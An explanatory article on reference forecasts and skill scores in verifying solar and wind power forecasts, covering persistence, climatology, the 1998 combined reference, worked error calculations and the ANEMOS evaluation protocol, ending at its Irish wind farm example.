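# Reference forecasts in the verification of solar and wind power forecasts

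## What a reference forecast is and how skill is calculated

A solar or wind power forecast estimates the electricity that a plant, or all the plants in a region, will deliver at some later time. Solar and wind output depends on the weather rather than on demand, so grid operators, power traders and plant owners plan around these forecasts every day. The need for forecasts grows as more plants are built. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (Khan, Bakht and colleagues, 2026) reports that solar panels met more than 10% of the world's electricity demand for the first time in 2024, and *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts* (Messner, Pinson and colleagues, 2020) puts wind's share of European demand at about 12%.

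Verification means comparing forecasts with what happened. It usually involves a second, much simpler forecast for the same hours, called the reference forecast, benchmark or baseline. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, defines this standard forecast as usually one that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare, such as a long-term average copied from a table. Skill is the fraction by which the error of the forecast being verified is smaller than the error of the reference.

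### Why an error is hard to interpret on its own

A wind power forecast with an average error of 5% of the farm's capacity may be good or unimpressive, depending on the site. At a calm site, where the turbines stand still for most of the year, always forecasting zero might do as well. On a ridge where weather fronts pass every other day, 5% would be excellent. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. Such a forecast is accurate without any skill from the forecaster because the weather is so easy to predict.

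Solar forecast errors can differ greatly between sites. *SolarBench* (2026), a benchmark for solar forecasts over the next minutes and hours, reports the error of assuming that conditions will not change. One hour ahead, the relative error was 0.19 in Nottingham, England, and 0.38 in Akwatia, Ghana. Across sites, the errors of deep-learning models were correlated with the error of this assumption, typically above 0.85. Wind farms differ too. The European project ANEMOS ran eleven forecasting models at offshore farms and at farms on flat, semi-complex and complex terrain, and *What performance can be expected by short-term wind power prediction models* examines how much accuracy depends on the site.

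### Forecast horizons and their users

Difficulty also depends on the forecast horizon, the time between when a forecast is issued and the moment it predicts. Khan and colleagues use the three common classes of horizon. Intra-hour forecasts look from a few seconds to one hour ahead, and plant operators use them to smooth sudden changes in output and to decide when to charge or discharge a battery. Intra-day forecasts look one to six hours ahead. Traders use them on the intraday market, and grid operators use them to schedule reserve power. Day-ahead forecasts look 24 to 48 hours ahead. Producers base their market bids on them, and system operators use them to decide which other power stations to run. Many countries, including Germany, Spain, China and the United States, now require day-ahead forecasts for large solar plants, according to *Forecasting Solar Radiation and Photovoltaic Power*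 (Lorenz, Nouri and colleagues, 2024). A nowcast is a forecast of the next minutes to a few hours built mainly on recent measurements or images, so it can belong to either of the first two classes.

The information useful for a forecast depends on its horizon, meaning how far ahead it looks. Sky cameras help for 10 to 20 minutes and satellite images for four to six hours. Beyond that, forecasters rely on numerical weather prediction, which solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer. In *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, Nguyen and Müsgens (2022) gathered 4,687 skill scores from 188 solar papers and found that the horizon affected skill more than any other factor they examined. A reference forecast therefore has to match the horizon of the forecast being tested.

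### Persistence and climatology

Two simple forecasts, persistence and climatology, are by far the most common references. Persistence is the forecast that a quantity will keep its last measured value. Climatology is the forecast that the quantity will equal its long-run average, either overall or for the hour and season being forecast.

A hypothetical wind farm has a capacity of 1,000 kW and has averaged 400 kW over several past years. At 11:00 it produces 600 kW. The wind then drops, and output falls to 560, 480, 400 and 240 kW over the next four hours. Each forecast below is for one hour ahead, and the last column shows the one the operator wants to evaluate.

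| Hour | Measured (kW) | Persistence (kW) | Climatology (kW) | Forecast under test (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 560 | 600 | 400 | 480 |
| 13:00 | 480 | 560 | 400 | 400 |
| 14:00 | 400 | 480 | 400 | 480 |
| 15:00 | 240 | 400 | 400 | 320 |

The persistence column is the measured column shifted by an hour, so it is always too high when the wind is falling. The climatology column is constant at 400 kW and matches the measurement at 14:00 by chance. If the forecast were issued three hours ahead instead of one, persistence for 15:00 would be the noon value of 560 kW, which is 320 kW too high. Climatology would still be 400 kW, and its error would still be 160 kW.

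Both definitions need adjusting for solar power. An average over all hours would forecast solar power at midnight, so Khan and colleagues average by month and hour. Carrying the noon output forward to 18:00 would not account for the sun getting lower, so solar forecasters usually carry forward the clear-sky index, the ratio of measured irradiance to the irradiance expected under a cloudless sky.

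### Measuring the error

Let f be a forecast, y the measured value and N the number of forecasts. The two most common error measures are the root mean square error and the mean absolute error:

RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ (f − y)² )

MAE = (1/N) Σ |f − y|

In the example, persistence is off by 40, 80, 80 and 160 kW. The squared errors are 1,600, 6,400, 6,400 and 25,600, and their mean is 10,000, so the RMSE is 100 kW. The MAE is 90 kW. Climatology is off by 160, 80, 0 and 160 kW, which gives an RMSE of 120 kW and an MAE of 100 kW. The forecast under test is off by 80 kW every hour, so its RMSE and MAE are both 80 kW.

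Squaring gives large errors more weight. The 15:00 error makes up 44% of the total absolute error of persistence and 64% of its total squared error. Messner and colleagues advise forecast users to pick the measure that resembles their own costs. MAE suits a user whose costs are proportional to the size of the error, which they consider by far the more common case. RMSE suits a user for whom large errors cost disproportionately more, as can happen when a grid operator has to buy increasingly expensive reserves.

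The choice of error measure can decide which forecast looks better. Messner and colleagues trained versions of one model on data from an Australian wind farm and tested them on 6,789 hours. The version trained to minimise absolute error had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 13.54% of capacity, against 14.27% for the version trained to minimise squared error. Their mean square errors were the same to two decimals. With the second version as reference, the first has a skill of 5% in MAE and about zero in mean square error.

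### The skill score

The general formula is

skill = (A_f − A_r) / (A_p − A_r)

where A is any measure of accuracy and the subscripts stand for the forecast, the reference and a perfect forecast. The numerator is the improvement that the forecast makes on the reference, and the denominator is the improvement that a perfect forecast would make. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, accordingly describes the result as the gain achieved as a share of the total possible gain. A perfect forecast has an RMSE of zero, so with RMSE as the measure the formula shrinks to

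skill = 1 − RMSE_f / RMSE_r

A value of 0 means no better than the reference and 1 means perfect. Below 0, the simple method was more accurate.

The forecast in the example has an RMSE of 80 kW, and its skill depends on the reference. Persistence has an RMSE of 100 kW, so the skill against it is 1 − 80/100, or 20%. Climatology has an RMSE of 120 kW, so the skill against it is 33%. A weighted average of persistence and climatology can be more accurate than either. If that average had an RMSE of 90 kW, the forecast's skill against it would be 11%.

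The same raw error can give different skill at different SolarBench sites. A relative RMSE of 0.25 at one hour ahead would give a skill of 34% over persistence in Akwatia but minus 32% in Nottingham.

A forecast and its reference must cover the same hours. Messner and colleagues point out that if a provider's forecasts are missing on the stormiest days, the evaluator has to drop those days for every competitor, or that provider gains an advantage.

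The measure matters as much as the reference. Mean square error (MSE) is RMSE before the square root, and a skill score built on it is

MSE skill = 1 − (RMSE_f / RMSE_r)² = 1 − (1 − S)²

where S is the RMSE skill. For S = 20% this gives 1 − 0.8², or 36%. For small values the MSE skill is nearly double the RMSE skill. The forecast from the example, scored against both references by all three measures, comes out like this:

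| Reference | MAE skill | RMSE skill | MSE skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| Climatology | 20% | 33% | 56% |

All these versions are in use. Weather researchers have long used the MSE version. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, analysed an MSE skill score with climatology as the reference, and CAWCR lists the MSE version under its other name, reduction of variance. Most solar papers use RMSE. Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts*, urged solar researchers to fix both the measure and the reference so that results from different places and years can be compared. Researchers have not always done so. Of the 320 solar papers they read in full, Nguyen and Müsgens had to discard 96 because the papers' skill scores used some other measure or reference, and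 another 22 that lacked necessary information, such as the horizon.

Wheatcroft doubts that it means much to read skill as a share of the possible improvement. Observations of the current weather are never exact, so even a flawless weather model could not produce perfect forecasts, and a skill of 100% is unattainable. A skill of 40% may be close to the limit for a given site and horizon or far below it, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

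Short trials bias the skill score. Suppose two forecasting systems are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. The MSE skill of one against the other should average zero, but Wheatcroft shows that it averages 1 − N/(N − 2), which is minus 25% for ten forecasts and minus 2% for a hundred. The bias arises because the error ratio has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero, so a lucky run for the reference can shift the average more than an unlucky one. For four forecasts the average is minus 100%, so the four hours at the invented wind farm illustrate the arithmetic but would be worthless as a trial. Wheatcroft prefers the difference between the two errors, which does not have this bias, but a short record can still mislead. In the first 200 hours of the Australian test, the model trained on squared error had the lower MAE, the reverse of the result over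 all 6,789 hours.

### The most accurate simple method

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, described it as generally agreed in weather verification that the standard of reference should be the naive method that produces the most accurate forecasts.

A reference forecast represents what a user could have had for free. A user with two free forecasts would choose the better one, so the benefit of a more elaborate forecast is what it adds to that one. Scoring against the worse one also credits the forecaster with the difference in error between the two simple methods. At the invented wind farm, the forecast under test reduces the RMSE of climatology by 40 kW, but persistence alone would have reduced it by 20 kW.

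Figures published by Khan and colleagues show the effect at a small solar plant in Porto, Portugal, over a full test year of day-ahead forecasts. Their best model had an RMSE of 11.61% of installed capacity, compared with 22.72% for persistence and 17.42% for climatology by month and hour. Persistence used output from 48 hours earlier, because the last complete day before each forecast was two days before the target. The model's skill is 49% against persistence and 33% against climatology. The chapter's headline figure is also 49%, because its reference, a persistence forecast based on the clear-sky index, was no better than plain persistence at this horizon. Climatology itself has a skill of 23% against persistence, although it contains no information about the coming day's weather. Under Murphy's rule, climatology would be the reference here and the model's skill would be 33%.

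Which forecasts the rule covers depends on what counts as simple. One of the baselines in Khan and colleagues' study is a linear regression that converts the irradiance from a weather model into power. Its RMSE was 14.10%, and the best model would have a skill of 18% measured against it. But the regression needs a weather forecast and two years of plant data, so it doesn't meet EUMeTrain's criterion of a forecast that takes no effort. It is the better reference for measuring what a complicated algorithm adds once a weather forecast is available. Similarly, Messner and colleagues suggest that a company thinking of replacing its forecasting system should use the current system as the reference.

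The most accurate simple method also changes with the horizon. Persistence is usually more accurate over the next few minutes, and climatology is more accurate once the latest measurement is no longer relevant. Meteorologists had worked out when each method is better more than 30 years before Murphy's paper, and had shown at about the same time that a weighted average of the two is more accurate than either. Murphy was surprised that these results had had so little influence on how forecasters chose their reference forecasts.

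## Wind forecasting and the case against persistence, to 1998

Murphy's complaint applied to wind energy as well as to weather forecasting. Wind researchers had been building statistical forecasts since the early 1980s and usually scored them against persistence.

### Early statistical predictors

An autoregressive model forecasts the next value of a series as a constant plus a weighted sum of the latest values, using the weights that would have worked best on past data. In 1984 Barbara Brown, Richard Katz and Allan Murphy, who also wrote the 1992 paper, published such a model for hourly wind speeds. Most wind speeds are moderate and a few are very high, so they modelled the square root of the speed, which is closer to a normal distribution. They also allowed for the daily cycle of the wind, and converted speed into power with a turbine's power curve, which gives the output at each wind speed.

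A year later, Ervin Bossanyi tried a Kalman filter, which adjusts its weights after each new measurement according to the error in its last forecast. Using the last six values, the filter forecast one-minute average wind speeds one step ahead with an RMSE up to 10% lower than that of persistence. The gain shrank with longer averaging periods and disappeared with hourly averages.

Gains stayed small in later work. Whiten and Tsoularis, in *Prediction of Power Generation from a Wind Farm*, a study of New Zealand data, put the typical published improvement over persistence at 5% to 20%. Giebel, Sørensen and Holttinen (2007), in *Forecast error of aggregated wind power*, put it at around 10% for time-series models. They attributed this gain to an averaging component in the models that pulls each forecast back towards the mean output. This improves the scores, they wrote, but does not always help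 the client.

A forecaster can get this effect without an elaborate model by moving the persistence forecast part of the way towards the average. The forecaster only has to decide how far to move it.

Statistical methods mattered most for the first few hours because weather models were slow. According to Giebel and colleagues, collecting the observations often took up to two hours and running the model took about two more, so the newest results started from atmospheric data that was four hours old. The model could then need up to six hours to settle after taking in new data. Its forecasts were typically most accurate three to six hours ahead, when they were about as accurate as persistence.

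A statistical predictor can also serve as the reference. *Kernel Methods for Short-term Spatio-temporal Wind Prediction*, by Dowell, Weiss and Infield, uses two nonlinear methods to forecast wind speed one to six hours ahead at six places in the Netherlands. It compares them with persistence and with two kinds of autoregressive model, one of which also uses past measurements from the other sites. Comparison with the autoregressive models isolates the gain from using past measurements in a nonlinear way, which comparison with persistence alone would have combined with the gain from using past measurements at all.

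The drawback of an autoregressive reference is that the evaluator has to choose how many past values to include, which period to fit the weights on and whether to transform the data. Two studies that both report skill "against an autoregressive model" may therefore have used references of different quality. The simplest version, with a single past value, leaves very little to choose. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (2022) points out that the weighted average of persistence and climatology is the same forecast as this one-value autoregressive model, which is one of the early statistical predictors.

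### The errors of persistence, climatology and their combination

Murphy gave expressions for the mean square errors of persistence, climatology and their best linear combination. To derive them, suppose a series y is stationary, meaning that its mean m, its variance s² (the average squared deviation from the mean) and the correlation r between values one forecast horizon k apart don't change over time. Let d = y − m be the deviation from the mean.

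Persistence forecasts y(t+k) with y(t), so its error is d(t+k) − d(t). The square of this is d(t+k)² − 2 d(t) d(t+k) + d(t)². On average the first and last terms are each s², and the product d(t) d(t+k) is r s² by the definition of correlation. This gives

MSE of persistence = 2s²(1 − r)

Climatology always forecasts m, so its error is d(t+k) and

MSE of climatology = s²

A weighted average a y(t) + (1 − a) m has the error d(t+k) − a d(t). Its mean square is s²(1 − 2ar + a²), which can be rearranged as

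MSE of the weighted average = s²(1 − r²) + s²(a − r)²

The second term is zero when the weight a equals the correlation r, and positive for any other weight. The best weight is therefore the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon, and

MSE of the combined reference = s²(1 − r²)

Persistence has a lower error than climatology when 2(1 − r) is less than 1, that is, when r is above 0.5. When r is zero, the MSE of persistence is 2s², twice that of climatology, because the latest measurement carries no information about the future and its own deviation from the mean adds to the error. The ratio in RMSE is √2, about 1.41. Weather researchers see the same limit in practice, and *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) treats it as a well-understood property of persistence at long lead times.

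The combined reference is never worse than either simple method, because persistence and climatology are special cases of the weighted average, with weights of 1 and 0. Its advantage over the better of the two is largest at r = 0.5, where both have an MSE of s² and the combination has an MSE of 0.75s², so its RMSE is 13% lower.

The 2024 weather study uses a common test, which counts a model as skilful when its RMSE is lower than that of both persistence and climatology. At r = 0.5, a model with an RMSE 10% lower than either would pass, yet a weighted average of persistence and climatology would be more accurate.

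Dividing the error of the combined reference by that of persistence gives its skill against persistence:

RMSE skill of the combined reference against persistence = 1 − √((1 + r)/2)

The gain from the weighted average is 5% when the correlation r is 0.8, 10% when it is 0.62 and 20% when it is 0.28, and it approaches 29% as r falls to zero. The gains of 5% to 20% in the wind literature are therefore about what a forecaster would get from a weighted average with no other information, provided the horizon is long enough for r to have dropped to between 0.8 and 0.3. Bossanyi's gain is different because, at a horizon of one minute, r is close to 1 and the average is almost no help.

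Murphy expected the scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if verifiers adopted the combined reference. The size of the fall depends on r and on which reference is replaced. A forecast whose MSE is half that of climatology has an MSE skill of 50% against climatology. Its skill against the combined reference is 33% if r is 0.5 and 48% if r is 0.2. For forecasts scored against persistence, the fall is larger when r is low. The same forecast has a skill of 69% against persistence when r is 0.2, and replacing persistence with the combined reference lowers that by 21 points.

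These results hold for mean square error when the series is stationary and the forecaster knows its mean and correlation. They may not hold for MAE. Wind farms spend many hours at low output and fewer near full power, so the forecast with the lowest MAE usually lies below the mean. A combination built on the mean can then have a higher MAE than a simpler method.

### The 1998 reference for wind power

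Torben Nielsen, Alfred Joensen, Henrik Madsen, Lars Landberg and Gregor Giebel, who worked at the Technical University of Denmark and the Risø National Laboratory, brought this argument into wind energy. Their paper, *A new reference for wind power forecasting*, appeared in the first volume of the journal *Wind Energy* in 1998, and Joensen (2002), in *Short-Term Wind Power Prediction*, a doctoral thesis, reprinted it. They proposed to replace persistence in the evaluation of forecasts up to 48 hours ahead with

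forecast for t + k = a_k p_t + (1 − a_k) p_mean

where p_t is the latest measured power, p_mean is the average power, and k is the number of time steps ahead. The weight a_k is the estimated autocorrelation at that horizon:

a_k = Σ (p_t − p_mean)(p_{t+k} − p_mean) / Σ (p_t − p_mean)²

with both sums running over the N − k pairs of measurements k steps apart. As in Murphy's analysis, this weight minimises the mean square error.

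Nielsen and colleagues explained physically why persistence does well over short horizons. The atmosphere changes slowly, on a time scale that can be estimated as the inverse of the Coriolis parameter, which describes the effect of the Earth's rotation on moving air. The parameter is about 10⁻⁴ per second, which gives a time scale of roughly three hours, and within that time the wind stays close to its present state. Beyond about 36 hours, they argued, the present flow carries no information about the future flow, so the correlation between them goes to zero.

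Their data came from a wind farm at Hollandsbjerg in Denmark. Joensen's thesis describes it as 30 turbines of 130 kW and two of 300 kW, or 4.5 MW in total. They used half-hourly averages of power and estimated the correlation separately for a summer and a winter period, each with 4,380 values, or about three months. The correlation between one half-hour and the next was 0.968 in both periods.

They then calculated the RMSE of persistence, the mean and the new reference over one year. Up to about three hours ahead, the new reference was almost identical to persistence. Beyond about 24 hours, it was close to the mean. In between, its error was well below that of either. At long horizons, persistence was worse than the mean. They concluded that evaluators should use the new reference for any horizon above about three hours. It needs only a series of measured power, so it takes little more effort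 than persistence.

Electricity companies were asking for forecasts well beyond three hours. The International Energy Agency's *Wind Forecasting Techniques* (2000), the proceedings of an expert meeting, includes interviews with seven American utilities. All of them named the next day, from midnight to midnight, as an important period, and most wanted hourly values. They needed the forecast between 6 and 9 in the morning, so the horizons ran from 15 to 42 hours. If the Danish half-hour correlation decays exponentially, the RMSE of persistence would be 12% above that of climatology at 15 hours and 37% above it at 42 hours.

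Nielsen and colleagues considered whether evaluators could share one table of correlations instead of each calculating their own. They rejected the idea because the correlation varied with the season, and they expected it to vary with the site. In summer at Hollandsbjerg, the correlation rose and fell with the time of day, because the wind has a daily cycle that is strongest in summer at Danish latitudes. They recommended calculating the correlation for each horizon from local measurements and using it only at that site.

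Ignoring this advice can give the weighted average a wrong weight, which adds (a − r)² s² to its mean square error (MSE). Whiten and Tsoularis fitted weights to wind speeds three hours ahead and found 0.79 for Wellington and 0.59 for Masterton, a town to the north-east. Using Wellington's weight at Masterton would raise the MSE of the reference by about 6% and its RMSE by about 3%. These increases are small, but they always favour the forecast under test.

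If the evaluator estimates p_mean and a_k from the months of the trial itself, the reference forecast contains information that no forecaster had at the time. Estimating them from an earlier period avoids this.

### A check on four years of New Zealand wind

Whiten and Tsoularis had a much longer record than the Danish researchers: 204,721 ten-minute averages from the Tararua wind farm, from March 1999 to July 2003, with wind speed scaled to run from 0 to 1. They calculated the error of persistence at horizons from ten minutes to two days. At each horizon they also fitted a regression that forecast wind speed from the current speed and a constant. Always forecasting a constant gave an error of 0.153.

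The table lists their errors next to those the formulas give when s = 0.153 and r is the regression coefficient of the current wind speed.

| Horizon | Coefficient of current speed | Persistence, measured | Persistence, formula | Regression, measured | Regression, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.941 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 3 hours | 0.845 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
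| 6 hours | 0.717 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 12 hours | 0.518 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| 18 hours | 0.393 | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.140 | 0.141 |
| 24 hours | 0.315 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 48 hours | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.197 | 0.150 | 0.151 |

In such a long record, this agreement is almost certain from the algebra. The measurements supply the correlation at each horizon, which falls below 0.5 soon after 12 hours. Persistence then becomes worse than a constant forecast. Its error is 0.150 at 12 hours, just under the constant's 0.153, and 0.168 at 18 hours.

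The regression's constant was unconstrained, but the fit reproduced the combined reference, in which the constant is (1 − a_k) times the mean. Dividing each fitted constant by one minus the fitted coefficient gives a value between 0.28 and 0.29 at every horizon from one hour to two days, which must be close to the farm's average wind speed on the 0 to 1 scale.

The regression's error was 4% lower than that of persistence at 3 hours, 7% at 6 hours, 13% at 12 hours and 19% at 24 hours. A method with two coefficients and no weather information matched most of the range that Whiten and Tsoularis reported from the literature. A forecast that improved on persistence by 15% a day ahead at this site would have been worse than the regression.

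### The same model scored against each reference

If the Hollandsbjerg correlation decays exponentially, then r = 0.968^k, with k in half-hours, and it falls to 0.5 after about 10 hours and 40 minutes. Suppose a forecasting model has an RMSE of 0.7s at every horizon, where s is the standard deviation of the farm's output. At 12 hours, k is 24 and r is 0.46. Persistence has an RMSE of s√(2 × 0.54), or 1.04s, and the combined reference has an RMSE of s√(1 − 0.46²), or 0.89s.

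| Horizon | r | RMSE of persistence | RMSE of combined reference | Skill against persistence | Skill against climatology | Skill against combined reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.68 | 0.80s | 0.74s | 13% | 30% | 5% |
| 12 hours | 0.46 | 1.04s | 0.89s | 33% | 30% | 21% |
| 24 hours | 0.21 | 1.26s | 0.98s | 44% | 30% | 28% |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows, but its skill against persistence more than triples between 6 and 24 hours because persistence gets worse. A reader who saw only that column might conclude that the model was especially good a day ahead. Climatology instead makes the model look too good at 6 hours. Nearly all of its 30% skill there comes from knowing the current output, which the combined reference uses too.

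Real weather forecasts can be more accurate than persistence but less accurate than climatology. Whiten and Tsoularis compared statistically corrected wind speed forecasts for Masterton with measurements from October 2003 to mid-January 2004. At 12 hours ahead, the forecast's error was 15% lower than that of persistence but 19% higher than that of a table of average wind speeds for each time of day. The table had an unfair advantage because its averages came from the same months. The forecast still contained useful information, since combining it with a regression on recent wind and the daily averages reduced the error by 11% compared with the regression alone.

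### Where exponential decay fails

Nielsen and colleagues found that the measured correlations at Hollandsbjerg matched the curve 0.968^k well at short horizons in both seasons. At longer horizons in summer, the correlation followed the daily cycle instead, so the 24-hour row of the example is unreliable for that season. If the true correlation at 24 hours were 0.4, for instance, the same model would have a skill of 36% against persistence instead of 44%, and 24% against the combined reference instead of 28%.

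Some of the departure could be chance, because wind in neighbouring half-hours is so similar that 4,380 values hold far less information than 4,380 independent ones would. By a standard approximation, a correlation estimated at a long horizon from such a record is uncertain by about 0.08. A single summer of data is enough to show that a daily cycle exists, but too little to estimate its size precisely.

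The exponential curve falls too fast for the Tararua record, which covers more than four years. The coefficient at one hour was 0.941. Exponential decay from that value gives 0.23 at 24 hours and 0.05 at 48 hours, but the measured coefficients were 0.32 and 0.17. One likely reason is seasonal variation. Days in the same season resemble each other more than days in different seasons, so output two days apart remains correlated around an annual mean. Using a separate average for each month would remove much of this seasonal effect.

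Noise causes the reverse problem at short horizons. The Masterton measurements were instantaneous wind speeds, which include brief gusts. Whiten and Tsoularis found a weight of 0.59 on the current speed for forecasts three hours ahead. Exponential decay from that value would give 0.35 at six hours and 0.21 at nine, but the fitted weights were 0.48 and 0.38. Gusts lower the correlation between any two readings, however close together, while the correlation due to slower weather changes fades more gradually. Measurement error has a similar effect and, as *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* notes, also adds to the forecast error.

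These failures affect the shortcut of measuring one correlation and raising it to a power. They don't affect the combined reference if the evaluator estimates a_k separately at each horizon, as the 1998 paper recommends.

A daily cycle does call for a change to the mean, however. An evaluator can replace the overall mean with the average for the time of day and apply the weight to the deviation from that average. Let D be the average at a given time of day. The forecast is then

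D(t+k) + a_k (y(t) − D(t))

Whiten and Tsoularis arrived at this form without setting out to. They fitted a regression with separate weights on the current wind speed, the average at the target time, and the change in the average between the current and target times. For Palmerston North, six hours ahead, the weights were 0.623, 0.376 and 0.619. The regression reduces to the formula above if the third weight equals the first and the second equals one minus the first. The fitted values match that condition to within 0.004. At Tararua the daily cycle was weak, and including it lowered the 24-hour error only from 0.1446 to 0.1444.

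### Forty-six years of Scottish wind

Früh (2012), in *Evaluation of simple wind power forecasting methods*, reported that wind farm operators still commonly used plain persistence, assuming that the wind four hours ahead would be the same as now, and tested whether simple alternatives did better. Früh took 46 years of hourly wind speeds from Machrihanish, on the west coast of Scotland, and converted them to power with the curve of a generic turbine that starts at 4 m/s, reaches full output at 12 m/s and shuts down at 25 m/s.

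The comparison had three predictors:

- persistence
- a linear extrapolation of the trend over the previous three hours
- the current output plus the average change at that time of day between now and the target hour

The trend method was the worst at almost every horizon, and its error grew quickly, as theory would predict. In a series whose correlation decays exponentially, the best forecast lies between the current value and the mean, whatever the recent trend. Extending a rise usually moves the forecast further from the mean, especially at longer horizons.

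Persistence and the daily-cycle method were similarly accurate. With forecasts made from power data, their ranking switched at a horizon of about six hours. When Früh forecast wind speed first and converted it to power, the daily-cycle method beat persistence at every horizon. Both methods had errors within 10% of capacity about 65% of the time one hour ahead and about 30% of the time at 12 hours. The results were qualitatively the same at six other Scottish sites.

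Früh advised operators either to keep their simple method or to move to much more powerful techniques, because small refinements seemed to make forecasts worse. The evidence is too limited to support this advice. The daily-cycle method carries today's deviation from the average forward in full, so it is persistence applied to the deviation, and its MSE at long horizons also tends to twice the variance of that deviation. Früh did not test climatology alone, or a forecast that shrinks the deviation as the horizon grows, as the combined reference does.

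Früh's measure may still have favoured persistence, because it counted how often a forecast fell within a fixed margin, and turbines often stay at zero or full output for hours. If a turbine with an average output of 40% of capacity is running at full power, and the correlation at the horizon is 0.7, the combined reference forecasts 82%. If the turbine then stays at full power, persistence is exactly right and the combined reference falls outside the 10% margin. A method can therefore have the lowest mean square error and still fall within the margin less often. Giebel and colleagues similarly remarked that pulling forecasts towards the mean does not always serve the client. Operators who need the likely output in the next few hours may reasonably keep persistence as a forecast even when evaluators replace it as a reference.

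### Slow adoption

The 1998 reference was simple to compute, but it did not displace persistence quickly. The 2005 protocol for evaluating wind power forecasts included it among the reference models, but Dowell (2014), in *Short-Term Spatio-Temporal Prediction of Wind Speed and Direction*, still called persistence the standard for judging weather-model forecasts 6 to 72 hours ahead. With the Danish correlation, the combined reference is 8% more accurate than persistence at 6 hours and 29% more accurate at 72 hours.

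Weather and climate researchers also use this idea, which they call damped persistence. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a study of AI weather models, used it as a statistical baseline for forecasts of weekly averages four weeks ahead. The baseline shrinks the current week's departure from the seasonal average and adds the result to the seasonal average for the target date. Solar researchers adopted the same combination only in 2019.

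## A shared protocol for wind power forecasts, 2002 to 2020

In the early 1990s hardly anyone in Europe forecast wind power routinely, apart from the users of two Danish systems, Prediktor and WPPT. After 2000 the number of systems in daily use grew quickly, but buyers had no good way to choose among them. According to *ANEMOS. Estudio sobre Predicción Eólica en la Unión Europea* (2007), a project summary by Spain's energy agency, IDAE, developers had tested their systems at different places and in different terrain, so nobody could compare the published errors. The choice mattered more in Spain from 2004, when a royal decree obliged wind farms above 10 MW to submit hourly output forecasts 30 hours in advance, unless they sold their power on the open market.

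The European Union funded the ANEMOS project to improve wind power forecasts and compare them properly. It began in October 2002 with 23 universities, weather services, grid operators, power companies and other organisations from seven countries. The researchers studied about 150 publications on wind power forecasting and evaluated more than ten prediction systems.

Comparing wind power forecasts required common rules. Madsen, Kariniotakis and colleagues (2004) presented a first version, *A protocol for standardizing the performance evaluation of short-term wind power prediction*, at a conference in Chicago. Madsen, Pinson and colleagues (2005) published the full protocol as *Standardizing the performance evaluation of short-term wind prediction models*. Henrik Madsen and Torben Skov Nielsen, two of its five authors, had helped propose the combined reference forecast in 1998.

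### The steps of the protocol

The evaluator first divides the farm's record into a training period, which developers may use to fit their models, and a test period, which they may not. An evaluator who uses climatology or the combined reference must also estimate the average output and any weights from the training period alone.

This makes the references less accurate, sometimes noticeably. Suppose a farm averages 30% of capacity over the training year and 40% over a windy winter test, with a standard deviation of 28% in the test. A forecast of the winter average would have an RMSE of 28%. The training average is 10 points too low, so its RMSE is √(28² + 10²), or 29.7%, which gives the forecast under test a slightly higher skill. An average of earlier winters could recover some of the lost accuracy.

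Evaluators then calculate the errors separately for each horizon and divide them by the farm's installed capacity. An error of 1.5 MW is 10% of capacity at a 15 MW farm and 30% at a 5 MW farm. Dividing by average output instead gives larger percentages. At a farm that averages a quarter of its capacity, an error of 10% of capacity is 40% of average output, so readers can't interpret either percentage without knowing which divisor the evaluator used.

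Madsen and colleagues set a minimum of three error measures: bias, MAE and RMSE. Bias is the average of the errors with their signs kept, so it shows whether a forecast is systematically too high or too low. Messner and colleagues use two invented forecasts to show why bias isn't enough by itself. One has a bias of only 0.01 of capacity but is almost uncorrelated with the measured output. The other has a much larger bias because it is always 0.2 too low, but it follows every rise and fall exactly, so adding a constant would make it perfect.

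Under the protocol, evaluators compare a forecast with a reference using the improvement score, which is the MAE or RMSE skill score written as a percentage and calculated separately for each horizon. The protocol describes several references, including persistence and the combined reference, so a reported improvement means little unless the evaluator names the reference used.

The evaluator also has to describe the operational setting, including how often the system issues a new forecast and when its input data arrive. These details affect the reference forecast too. Persistence based on a measurement from six hours ago is a much weaker reference than persistence based on the latest one, although both are called persistence.

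### The warning about R²

Many wind studies also reported R², the coefficient of determination, which people often read as the share of the variation in output that a forecast explains. Madsen and colleagues warned against relying on it. In their form, it compares the forecast's mean square error with that of the average:

R² = 1 − MSE / MSE of the average

R² here is the MSE skill score with climatology as the reference. For persistence it equals 2r − 1, which is negative when the correlation r is below 0.5. A negative value means that the forecast had a larger mean squared error than the climatological average, so this R² is neither a proportion nor a square.

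Other authors use R² for the squared correlation between forecasts and measurements, which can't be negative and for persistence equals r². With the Danish curve, persistence 12 hours ahead has an R² of 0.21 as a squared correlation and −0.08 by the other definition. At 24 hours the values are 0.04 and −0.58. The squared correlation also ignores errors of scale, so a forecast that was always half the measured output would score a perfect 1.

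R² depends on how much output varied during the test period. An RMSE of 10% of capacity gives an R² of 0.89 if the standard deviation of output is 30% of capacity, and 0.75 if it is 20%. A forecaster could therefore get a lower R² in a calm summer than in a stormy winter, even if the errors were the same size.

The warning had limited effect even within ANEMOS. IDAE published curves of R² by forecast horizon for three of the project's test farms and described R² as ranging from 0 for bad forecasts to 1 for perfect ones.

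### The Irish wind farm

Madsen and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on hourly forecasts up to two days ahead for an Irish wind farm, over three months in the winter of 2003. At the first horizons the improvement over persistence was about −10%, so the forecasting system was less accurate than repeating the last measurement. The improvement rose with the horizon to almost 55%.

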